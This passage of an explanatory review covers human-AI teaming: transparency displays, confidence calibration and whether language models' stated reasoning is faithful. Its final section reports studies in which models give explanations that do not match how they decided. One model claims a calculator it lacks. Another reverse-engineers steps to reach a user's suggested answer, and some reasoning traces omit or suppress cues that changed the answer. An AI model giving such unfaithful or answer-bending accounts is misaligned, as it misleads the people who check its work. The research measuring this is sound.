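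One group of 20 saw only the proposal and accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong detours, about what chance would produce. A second group also saw a short reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and accepted only 1.14. The third group was also told how old the information was, and accepted 2.65. The correct rejection rates were therefore about 0.46, 0.81 and 0.56. The groups rejected correct advice about equally often. Total scores were 14.1, 15.7 and 14.7 out of 18, but the differences were not statistically reliable.

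Wright and colleagues think that the age of the information made the situation more ambiguous, so people deferred to the agent. Their other measures suggest that better understanding did not lead to better decisions. The third group did best on questions about what was around the convoy, and scores for predicting what would happen next rose steadily from the first group to the third. Yet people who knew more about the situation were worse at rejecting bad detours. The researchers suspect that the third group paid more attention to the convoy's surroundings and less to the route.

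In the second experiment, another 60 people could see hazards on both the original route and the detour. The three groups accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 of the six wrong proposals, with no significant difference between them. These participants already had most of what they needed to judge a detour, so the agent's reasons could add less. They scored about 13 out of 18, lower than in the first experiment, even though they caught more errors, so they must have rejected more good advice. Having more information of their own seems to have made them more critical of the agent but no better at judging its proposals overall.

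### Reliable aids, and reasons without advice

People have less reason to check an aid that is usually right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether fuller reasons could make up for that. In their version of the vehicle task, 193 participants worked with an aid that was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions. Everyone could see the aid's final score for each vehicle on each measure, and half could also see how it had calculated those scores.

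A hit required participants to judge correctly both whether the aid's information was accurate and whether its advice was right. This is stricter than the usual hit rate, so the results do not fit the accuracy formula. Showing the calculation raised this stricter hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94. It helped most with the unreliable aid. Participants had fewer hits with that aid than with the reliable one, but the gap disappeared when they saw the calculation.

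Seeing the calculation made no overall difference to how often participants rejected wrong advice. Among those who could see it, participants with the reliable aid rejected 65 per cent of wrong advice, against 76 per cent for those with the unreliable one. People who had learned to expect right answers probably looked less closely at the calculation. The experimenters did not track eye movements, however, so they could not rule out that participants had looked and failed to understand. In either case, a fuller display did not protect people against the rare errors of a reliable system, the situation that most worried Bainbridge and Endsley.

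If advice discourages people from studying the reasons, a designer might do better to show the information without the advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, examined this by giving 142 students no extra information, some, or the full calculation. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without, and the recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time.

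Students without recommendations seemed to study the information more, and were slightly better at judging whether it was accurate (94 per cent, against 93 for students with recommendations). But the extra information did not improve their choices. Among students with recommendations, those who had the extra information chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, more often than those who did not. Reasons may therefore be mainly useful for checking advice, but the evidence is weak, because the benefit of extra information did not differ significantly between students with and without recommendations.

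The 91 per cent was higher than both the aid's own 82.5 per cent and the 86 per cent that students had managed unaided in training, so the team did better than either member alone. Students with the extra information also leaned more towards agreeing with the aid, as in the earlier vehicle experiments. They took longer to reach correct decisions, averaging 17.8 seconds compared with 14.2 without the extra information. Most of that delay came from the middle version, which showed only the results of the calculation. Students who could see the full calculation were about four seconds faster, perhaps because they did not have to work out where the scores came from.

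### Trust ratings can point the wrong way

In these experiments, people's scores on trust questionnaires often changed independently of what they did, although designers hope that information will change people's trust in a system and that this will change how much they rely on it.

In the first convoy experiment, the group that saw short reasons caught the most errors but reported the least trust in the agent, averaging 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that also saw the age of the information averaged 61.6, although it accepted more than twice as many wrong detours. The group without reasons averaged 58.6, which was not reliably different from the group with short reasons. A designer who chose among the three displays by trust ratings alone would have picked the one that showed the age of the information. Wright and colleagues interpret the low ratings as a sign that people were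 judging the agent more critically.

The vehicle experiments show other mismatches between trust and decisions. In the study by Tatasciore and colleagues, fuller reasons raised trust from 2.29 to 2.58 on a five-point scale among students who saw no confidence labels, but did not change how often they rejected wrong advice. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, seeing the aid's calculation changed people's decisions but not their trust, which depended strongly on how reliable the aid was. In the 2025 experiment, students trusted the system more when it showed the full calculation than when it showed only the results, but they did not choose significantly better.

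A trust score of 2.58 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of correct advice, so the questionnaire cannot show whether a student trusted a 75 per cent reliable aid too much or too little. A single rating at the end of a shift would also not distinguish trust in the system as a whole from trust in the proposal on the screen. A dispatcher may think well of the AI in general and still need to reject its east bridge proposal tonight.

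### Supervising a nuclear plant

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and all of them answered one proposal at a time. Operators in industry more often watch a system that is already acting and step in when something goes wrong. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review summarises three simulator experiments in which Skraaning and Jamieson studied this kind of work with licensed nuclear operators.

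The first two experiments concerned automation of individual components. Their displays showed an automatic controller's activity next to the equipment it controlled, and operators could open further screens for details. With these displays, operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations, completed more of their goals and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, some operators also received spoken messages. They rated their situation awareness higher when the messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

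The third experiment replaced these separate controllers with a single agent that started up the whole plant from cold. Some operators had to infer what it was doing from readings such as temperatures and pressures. Others had two additional displays showing the agent's current step, its alerts, the actions still to come and a history of what it had done. Even with this much detail, operators with the additional displays reported no better awareness and no lower workload, and reached their goals no more often. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked less of the plant's information.

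The operators now had to watch the agent as well as the plant, and van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that they lacked the capacity to do both while the new displays drew their attention to the agent. In the earlier experiments, the automation's activity appeared next to the equipment, so an operator looking at a pump could also see what its controller was doing. The placement of the information may therefore explain much of the difference. But the third experiment also changed the kind of automation and the operator's job, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the displays.

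### Reviews of the evidence

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted their 17 experiments by what the person had to do. When people responded to proposals, transparency generally improved their decisions without adding to their workload, though the effect on response times was mixed. When people supervised automation and intervened if necessary, the results were moderately favourable, with the third nuclear experiment as the main exception. When people only monitored, the results were unclear, partly because researchers seldom measured how well people performed. Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one, the increase was mostly in "physical" workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

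The tally is favourable, but it counts a small improvement as much as a large one, because many of the papers reported too few statistics for the reviewers to combine effect sizes. Twelve of the experiments used people who were not experts in the work, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

Statistical syntheses have not settled whether transparency helps. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens was favourable to it. Tatasciore and colleagues cite that meta-analysis, along with two narrative reviews, as evidence that fuller information can improve the use of automation without taking more time or effort. However, Rajabiyazdi's synthesis found no reliable average benefit, and in some experiments transparency made performance worse. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, again with unmanned vehicles, more transparency made people more inclined to agree with advice,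 less likely to reject it when it was wrong, and worse at telling right advice from wrong.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers average different measures. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, a reviewer who looked at overall accuracy would record a clear benefit, one who looked at correct rejections would record none, and one who looked at response bias might record a harm. In the first convoy experiment, correct rejections improved greatly, but the improvement in overall accuracy was uncertain. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach different conclusions from the same experiments, and their disagreement would be of little help in judging whether a particular display works.

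The effects also seem to vary, perhaps depending on what the extra information allowed people to do. In the convoy experiment, participants who read that the agent wanted to avoid fog could check its reasoning with a single comparison, against a message that the fog had cleared. In the vehicle task, students had to check several adjustments against the map within 25 seconds. The bar graph also showed them the totals, so they didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. When the Recommender was right, this would have corrected students who had miscalculated and were about to reject good advice, which may be why the hit rate rose. When the Recommender was wrong, the graph showed the wrong totals just as clearly. Some students would have spotted the mistake and others would have been misled, so the two effects could have cancelled out. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested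 it directly.

The effect of giving reasons also depended on what people already knew. Short reasons helped convoy operators who had no information about the detour and had been accepting about half of the bad detours. In the second experiment, operators already rejected five out of six bad detours without the agent's reasons, which left little room for improvement. The better screen in the control room could help or make little difference, depending on whether the AI is the dispatcher's only source of information about closures or the police normally phone to report them.

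People may not study every explanation closely. When an aid is right nine times in ten, doing so takes a lot of work and only occasionally helps, and results from 2023 suggest that people cut back on it. Laboratory experiments may overstate the benefits of transparency. Students in the vehicle tasks learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, which kept reminding them that it could fail, whereas a dispatcher may never find out that another route would have been faster. The students also had nothing else to do, while the nuclear operators had a plant to run. Other demands on people's time could make a good summary of the reasons more valuable, since it saves them from working everything out, or could keep them from reading it at all.

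An average across studies does not describe the effect of any one display well, because the displays differ so much in form. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the quick decisions in their 2025 experiment to simple graphical symbols, and note that some earlier studies used long texts or complex pictures.

In nearly all of these experiments, the displayed reasons came from the same calculation or script that produced the advice, which made the operator's job easier. When the Recommender failed to account for rain, the rain was also missing from the graph, so anyone who compared the graph with the map could find the mistake. An explanation of a learned model's output may not reflect the model's error, so a person could study it closely without finding the mistake.

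## Showing confidence and known weaknesses

An operator who cannot find the mistake in an explanation may still decide well if the AI shows how likely it is to be wrong. The dispatcher could give a route marked "40 per cent sure" more scrutiny than one marked "90 per cent sure" without knowing how the router ranked either. This works only if the percentages reflect how often the router is right and the dispatcher can improve on the routes it is unsure about.

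### What an AI can report about its own reliability

Overall accuracy is the simplest thing to report, for example that 80 of every 100 proposed routes are the best ones. The dispatcher can use it to judge how far to rely on the AI in general, but it is the same for every call. Confidence in the current case is the probability that a particular proposal is the best route. A list of known weaknesses describes the kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong, such as calls that come within 15 minutes of a road closure. The dispatcher has to recognise such a case, but then knows what to check.

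An AI can also report where its doubt arises. The National Academies take their four sources of uncertainty from a model by Endsley and Jones, and in the control room each would call for a different response:

- **Data.** Information may be missing, late, conflicting or from a poor source. If the bridge record is 20 minutes old, a phone call can settle the matter.
- **Interpretation.** The system may combine or classify good data wrongly. Stationary cars on the bridge could mean a queue or a closure, and a traffic camera might show which.
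- **Forecast.** Traffic may change in the next nine minutes. No phone call removes this doubt, but the dispatcher can prefer a route with a narrower range of arrival times.
- **Choice of action.** The nearest crew may arrive on time without the equipment the patient needs, so the dispatcher might send a second one.

A system has to calculate its confidence from something it can measure. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, gives the example of a satellite navigation device that could use the number of satellites in contact, the strength of their signals and the age of its maps. With a strong signal and new maps, such a device would report high confidence in a route over a bridge that closed a minute ago. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that a confidence display can mislead people in this way when the system has no access to a relevant fact. A list of known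 weaknesses can partly address this problem, because designers can compile it from failures that the system did not detect.

### Calibration, with an example

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. If a calibrated router marks 80 proposals "90 per cent sure", about 72 of them will be right.

Suppose two routers each handle 100 calls and each proposes the best route 80 times. Each labels 80 of its proposals "90 per cent sure" and the other 20 "40 per cent sure". Router A's labels are calibrated, while router B assigns them at random. The dispatcher accepts every proposal labelled "90 per cent sure" and decides the other 20 calls alone, getting 60 per cent of them right.

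| | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when "90 per cent sure"** | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| **Right when "40 per cent sure"** | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| **Right overall, accepting everything** | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| **Right overall, with the dispatcher deciding the doubtful calls** | 84 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The same dispatcher, following the same policy, gains four calls with router A and loses four with router B. In general:

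change in team accuracy = share of low-confidence cases × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

For router A, the gain from the labels is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 4 percentage points. If the dispatcher got only 40 per cent of the doubtful calls right, the labels would bring no gain, and at 30 per cent the team would get two more calls wrong in every 100 by using them. This is a real possibility, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The dispatcher is most likely to do better with information the router lacks, such as the police officer's call.

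The formula compares the policy with accepting every proposal. A dispatcher who already examines each one has less to gain from the labels, though they might save time.

As well as being calibrated, useful confidence has to discriminate, which means it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A third router could mark all 100 proposals "80 per cent sure" and be perfectly calibrated, but the dispatcher could not use its labels to decide which routes to check.

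### When low confidence means "probably wrong"

Displaying a decision aid's confidence clearly helped pilots in a flight simulator experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70 per cent according to Price. The other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. They had fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

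The aid's confidence was unusually informative. Tatasciore and colleagues report that its advice was right 89 per cent of the time when confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. A pilot who was right slightly more than a quarter of the time would therefore do better than the low-confidence advice. A common strategy was to reject all such advice, which avoided many errors but also discarded the quarter that was right.

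In Tatasciore and colleagues' own vehicle task, the lower label meant that the advice was correct 60 per cent of the time. Rejecting all advice with that label would have done more harm than good, and the labels brought no overall benefit. The two results are compatible, because the other experiment's display separated good advice from bad sharply enough to give people an easy rule to follow, whereas a 60 per cent label still leaves them to judge each case.

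The icing experiment doesn't show whether the confidence display drew pilots' attention away from other tasks. The pilots also had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. According to Price, every pilot missed it, with or without the display, so detection could not have been any worse with the display.

### The ship-collision experiments

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, compared giving people an explanation beforehand with showing them a confidence rating for each piece of advice. Students steered a simulated ship to avoid colliding with another, using advice from an aid called Caskade. The rules they had learned favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better.

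In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade weighed the distance between the ships as they passed, the deviation from the original course, and the collision rules. Caskade was right in 28 of the 32 scenarios that required a turn. Students followed 72 per cent of its correct turn recommendations, compared with 66 per cent in an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues with an aid that ignored the rules. Most of the increase came from left turns, where compliance rose from 48 to 61 per cent. Students also followed wrong advice less often, 68 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent. Pharmer and colleagues think people accept a breach of the rules more readily when they know the aid has taken the rules into account.

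The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because it is between two experiments, and the aid's algorithm changed along with the instructions. An aid that counts the rules will recommend a left turn only when the case for it is strong, so students may have been responding to better advice. The baseline is also uncertain. The paper's introduction puts compliance with left-turn advice in the earlier experiment at 63 per cent, and compliance did not increase from that figure, though it may cover a different set of trials. The paper is also inconsistent about safety. Its discussion of the first experiment says that safety improved, but its general discussion says that ships passed at equivalent distances in the old and new experiments and treats the expected improvement as unconfirmed.

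In the second experiment, which was a cleaner test, half of the 56 students saw Caskade's confidence as a percentage beside each recommendation. The percentages made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw them followed 61 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and the others followed 51 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

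Caskade's stated confidence rose with its accuracy, but by far too little. On the hardest problems it stated 65 to 69 per cent confidence and was right 59 per cent of the time. On the easiest it stated 75 to 80 per cent and was always right. A student who took these numbers literally would have expected at least one in five of the recommendations on the easiest problems to be wrong, but none were.

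The students may also have learned much of this for themselves. Averaged over both groups, compliance fell from 81 per cent on easy problems to 73 on moderate ones and 64 on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that the students had noticed from the feedback after each trial that Caskade failed more often on hard problems. If so, they learned little new from the percentages.

Other experiments have also found no benefit from showing an aid's confidence. Price's participants chose prescription drug plans with an aid that showed its confidence as numbers, bars, pie charts, colours or faces. None of these formats changed trust or performance compared with not showing confidence. Bartlett and McCarley, whose work Tatasciore and colleagues summarise, tried several formats in a task where people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, and found no improvement.

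Alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high", helped people in experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, where participants had a second task to do at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people depend more on confidence information when they have less time to verify the advice. A good confidence label may therefore be more useful to a dispatcher with two other callers waiting than to a student with no other task.

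### Teaching a second model where the first one fails

A confidence score doesn't show the operator which kinds of cases the model tends to get wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to identify these kinds of cases from a model's errors. Their model, a random forest, combined many decision trees to predict whether a person in California earned more than 80,000 dollars a year. It was right for 80 per cent of people who were not in its training data.

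The researchers then trained a single decision tree on the same training data to predict whether the forest's answer was right. Because the forest was right about 90 per cent of the people in that data, a tree could have scored well by always predicting a right answer. They therefore trained it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This "flaw" tree was 66 per cent accurate, so it was a rough guide to the forest's weaknesses.

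Each path through such a tree describes a group of people by features such as age, education and working hours. The display could have shown participants which kinds of people the forest misjudged, but the tree had 517 nodes, and the researchers feared that showing even one path would overwhelm people. Participants saw only the forest's accuracy for similar individuals, such as 82.5 per cent, beside its overall accuracy of 80 per cent, so in practice the experiment compared two kinds of number.

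The 272 participants each judged 40 people's incomes, with these average scores:

| Information shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 78.0% |
| **Prediction only** | 79.0% |
| **Prediction and overall accuracy** | 79.6% |
| **Prediction and confidence** | 82.5% |
| **Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people** | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, whom the researchers had recruited separately. These two groups got about two more answers right out of 40. They also did slightly better than the AI, which got 32 right. Stating the overall accuracy barely helped, as one would expect, because that number never changes.

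The AI's eight errors show the effect of the case-by-case numbers. The researchers had chosen four for which both numbers were suitably low and four for which both were misleadingly high. The table below gives the odds of accepting the wrong prediction (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it), relative to the odds for participants who saw only predictions.

| | Confidence shown | Accuracy for similar people shown |
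|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, with a low number** | 0.61 times the odds | 0.55 times the odds |
| **Wrong, with a high number** | 2.8 times the odds | 1.9 times the odds |

People followed the numbers, catching more of the errors that the AI flagged and fewer of those it did not. Over all eight errors, neither display made a significant difference. Accuracy rose mainly because people accepted more of the correct predictions, as in the vehicle experiments. Behzad and colleagues conclude that the flaw tree gave slightly better calibrated trust than plain confidence, but the differences between the two displays on these errors were not statistically significant.

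A plain description of a weakness might work better than a percentage, because it can prompt a specific check. "Closures from the last 15 minutes may be missing" would prompt the dispatcher to check the police officer's report, whereas "70 per cent accurate for similar calls" would not. Behzad and colleagues did not test such descriptions. General warnings are not always enough. Knowing how many false alarms to expect from an aid, for example, does not help people pick out which alarms are false. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that giving people this number in a mine-detection task did not significantly improve their ability to find mines.

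### What readers infer from fluent answers

Language models usually answer in prose without giving a numerical confidence, so readers have to guess from the wording how reliable an answer is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well readers do this. The researchers obtained a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers or, for short answers, from the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, without any probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

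The researchers looked for two gaps between the model's confidence in its answers and the reader's confidence in them. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's real accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. A discrimination gap means the model has some information about its own errors that its text does not convey.

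The 301 participants, most of whom had little expertise in the subjects, read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, expressing doubt where that confidence was low, participants judged accuracy better.

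Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them. People may overestimate accuracy less in everyday use, where more of the answers are right. The models are also old. But the finding about length is as much about readers as about models, so it matters for any team whose AI writes its advice as text. A dispatcher who received three fluent paragraphs in favour of the east bridge might take their length as evidence that the advice was right.

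### How well current models state their confidence

Small models often give a useless number when asked how confident they are. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time under a simple prompt, whether or not they are right. A model's internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones considerably better than its stated confidence does.

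Larger models do better, though unevenly. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers scored the results with the Brier score:

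Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and in the long run a model gets its best score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. Router A would score 0.12 and router B 0.20. The router that always states 80 per cent would score 0.16 despite its perfect calibration, because the score also penalises failing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

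Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25 per cent (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25 per cent or 80 to 100 per cent.

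ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but those were the two leaders, which tie to three decimal places. The five models below the guessing baseline are better evidence that accuracy and well-placed confidence can come apart. So is the contrast between the two Gemini 3.1 models. A control room that switched to a smaller model from the same family could keep the same confidence display while the numbers on it lost their meaning. Newer models had come out by the end of 2026, and their confidence would need its own test.

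When a team includes more than one AI, 90 per cent confidence from one system may not mean the same as 90 per cent from another. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents built by different people. On some questions the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations. In one case the players had correctly named nitrogen as the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent proposed carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other proposed nitrogen with 87 per cent. The players kept nitrogen, but they would have lost the points if they had followed the more confident agent.

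When teams based a decision on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3 per cent of the time. That figure comes from few cases, because teams relied on the scores in just 2.2 per cent of the decisions that the researchers classified. The agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The players mostly relied on agreement between the agents (55 per cent of these decisions) or their own knowledge (35 per cent). An agent's reputation guided only 2 per cent. Its record mattered more when players decided whether to mute it, which stopped it from answering certain questions on its own. Recent accuracy was the best predictor of that choice, and teams muted agents up to 30 per cent more often on topics where the agents were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting earned eight of the nine teams extra points, although 73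 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than ideal. The teams also improved at choosing between agents that disagreed, from 27 per cent correct choices to 75 per cent over the rounds. They learned this from quick feedback that a dispatcher may never get.

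## Whether an AI's stated reasoning matches how it decided

A rule-based aid can print the rules it applied, but a language model generates its reasons word by word, with no guarantee that they describe the computation behind its answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks whether a model that writes out its steps is sometimes "fabricating a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

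Researchers call a stated reason faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the decision. A reason can be true and sensible without being faithful. Suppose the control room replaces its router with a language model, which proposes the east bridge and writes that the highway authority lists the bridge as open. That is true, but the model may have proposed the bridge because the dispatcher accepted it on the last six calls, and it might have done the same without the road data. If so, a dispatcher who checks the listing will confirm the stated reason without learning what led to the proposal, and correcting the listing won't change the next one.

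A designer can avoid part of the problem by leaving the decision to conventional software. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer. In the control room, the language model would turn a phone call into a closure on the map, and the old router would rank the routes and report how it ranked them. The model could still mistranslate the call, and Young notes that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that nobody can write as a program.

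### Traces, summaries, justifications and internal readings

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working on a problem, before it gives its answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can affect the answer, though it doesn't always.

Operators seldom see the trace itself. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary. A summary can omit a reason to doubt the AI's answer. If the trace includes a warning that the bridge record may be out of date, but the summary includes only "checked road closures", the dispatcher has less reason to doubt the route than if they had read the trace.

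When an AI explains an answer afterwards, for instance because an operator asks why, the explanation cannot have shaped the answer. The model may be describing what it did or justifying a conclusion it already had. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) created both situations with maths problems. Each of seven open models either solved a problem step by step or was given the correct answer and told to justify it. The researchers kept only the correct solutions, so both kinds of text ended at the same answer. Probes found a difference between the two in all seven models, but it was smallest in those trained on the output of reasoning models.

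Researchers can study how a model reached an answer without relying on the model's own account. They examine the numbers the network computes while producing the answer and try to work out what those numbers represent. Their interpretation can be wrong, but they can test it by changing the numbers and observing what happens to the answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares what Claude 3.5 Haiku did internally with what it wrote. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they usually serve many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore built a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. They traced which features activate which others on each prompt to produce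 partial diagrams of the steps from question to answer. Because these diagrams describe the replacement model, the researchers checked them by suppressing features in the original.

When the prompt was 36 + 59, the diagram showed two paths running side by side:

- **A rough estimate.** Features for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That one fed into a feature for a sum near 92.
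- **An exact last digit.** Other features registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. A memorised table of one-digit sums then gave a total ending in 5.

The model combined the two. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, with the rough estimate in place of the carried 1. The model's explanation was right only about the final digit, which did come from adding 6 and 9.

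Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, in which people describe carrying digits. It learned to add as training adjusted the network to make better predictions, and nothing in that training required its explanations to match its method. On this view, the model had no access to its method when it wrote the explanation, so it was not hiding it.

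This kind of error matters even when the answer is right, because it can give people a wrong mental model. Someone who believed the carrying explanation would expect mistakes in sums that need a carry and worry less about 41 + 52, which doesn't need one. But the two-path method could also get that sum wrong. If the rough estimate were 87 instead of 93, the nearest number ending in 3 would be 83.

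The model wrote its account of the addition after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning written before the answer, and found that it sometimes matched the model's internal activity and sometimes did not. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would take the root of 64, and its internal activity showed that it did. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the diagram of its internal activity showed no sign of any calculation.

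In a third case, the problem involved multiplying that cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out an answer of 4 by hand. The model divided 4 by 5 internally, then wrote 0.8 as the value of the cosine so that its steps led to the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model still reached the correct root when the user suggested a wrong one.

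This third case should worry anyone who uses an AI as a second opinion. A dispatcher who types "I make it fourteen minutes by the motorway, is that right?" may get back a calculation that ends at fourteen because the question contained that number. The answer would then be no evidence that the estimate is right. The dispatcher could avoid this problem by asking for the time without giving a figure.

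These examples show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. For the cosine problem, they also had a clear idea beforehand of what they might find. The diagram didn't show why the model used the suggested answer.

### The hint test

To estimate how often stated reasoning leaves out something that mattered, researchers need a method that works on thousands of answers. The most common one is the hint test, which requires only the model's inputs and outputs:

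1. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B.
2. The researcher asks the same question again with a cue that points to another option, for example "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, the researcher concludes that the cue influenced the model. All other cases drop out.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the trace. If the trace acknowledges the cue, the case counts as faithful. If it argues for C entirely on other grounds, the case counts as unfaithful.

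The result is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the cue ÷ all influenced cases

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They put cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

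Those models predated today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of cue. By Young's account, when a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates a little, then stopped helping.

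Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which others can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the cues changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases. This count excludes the sixth, which only reordered the options and rarely had any effect. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two models, both with 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

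Young scored every case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the cue. In the other, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

| What the cue claimed | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
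| **The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation** | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| **A Stanford professor believes it** | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| **The question's metadata lists it as the answer** | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| **The automatic grader expects it** | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| **Someone got it by breaking into the answer key** | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's row shows how much the definition of faithfulness matters. A model might mention in its trace that a professor favours C, say it will consider the question afresh, and then argue for C on scientific grounds. The phrase search would count that trace as faithful, while a judge looking for dependence on the cue could reasonably count it as unfaithful. The panel also saw at most 4,000 characters of each trace, and some models typically wrote several times that, so it may have missed later acknowledgements.

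DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, nearly double the 39 per cent that Yanda Chen's group had found. Young gives three likely reasons: the new cues were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Because the score depends on the experiment as well as the model, results from different experiments are hard to compare. In both experiments, though, DeepSeek-R1's traces often omitted a cue that had changed its answer.

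Young also searched for cue-related words in the trace and in the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in their answers. But the instructions asked for one option, so the answers may have left out the cue simply because they were short. Either way, a dispatcher who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements in the trace.

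### What the hint test cannot show

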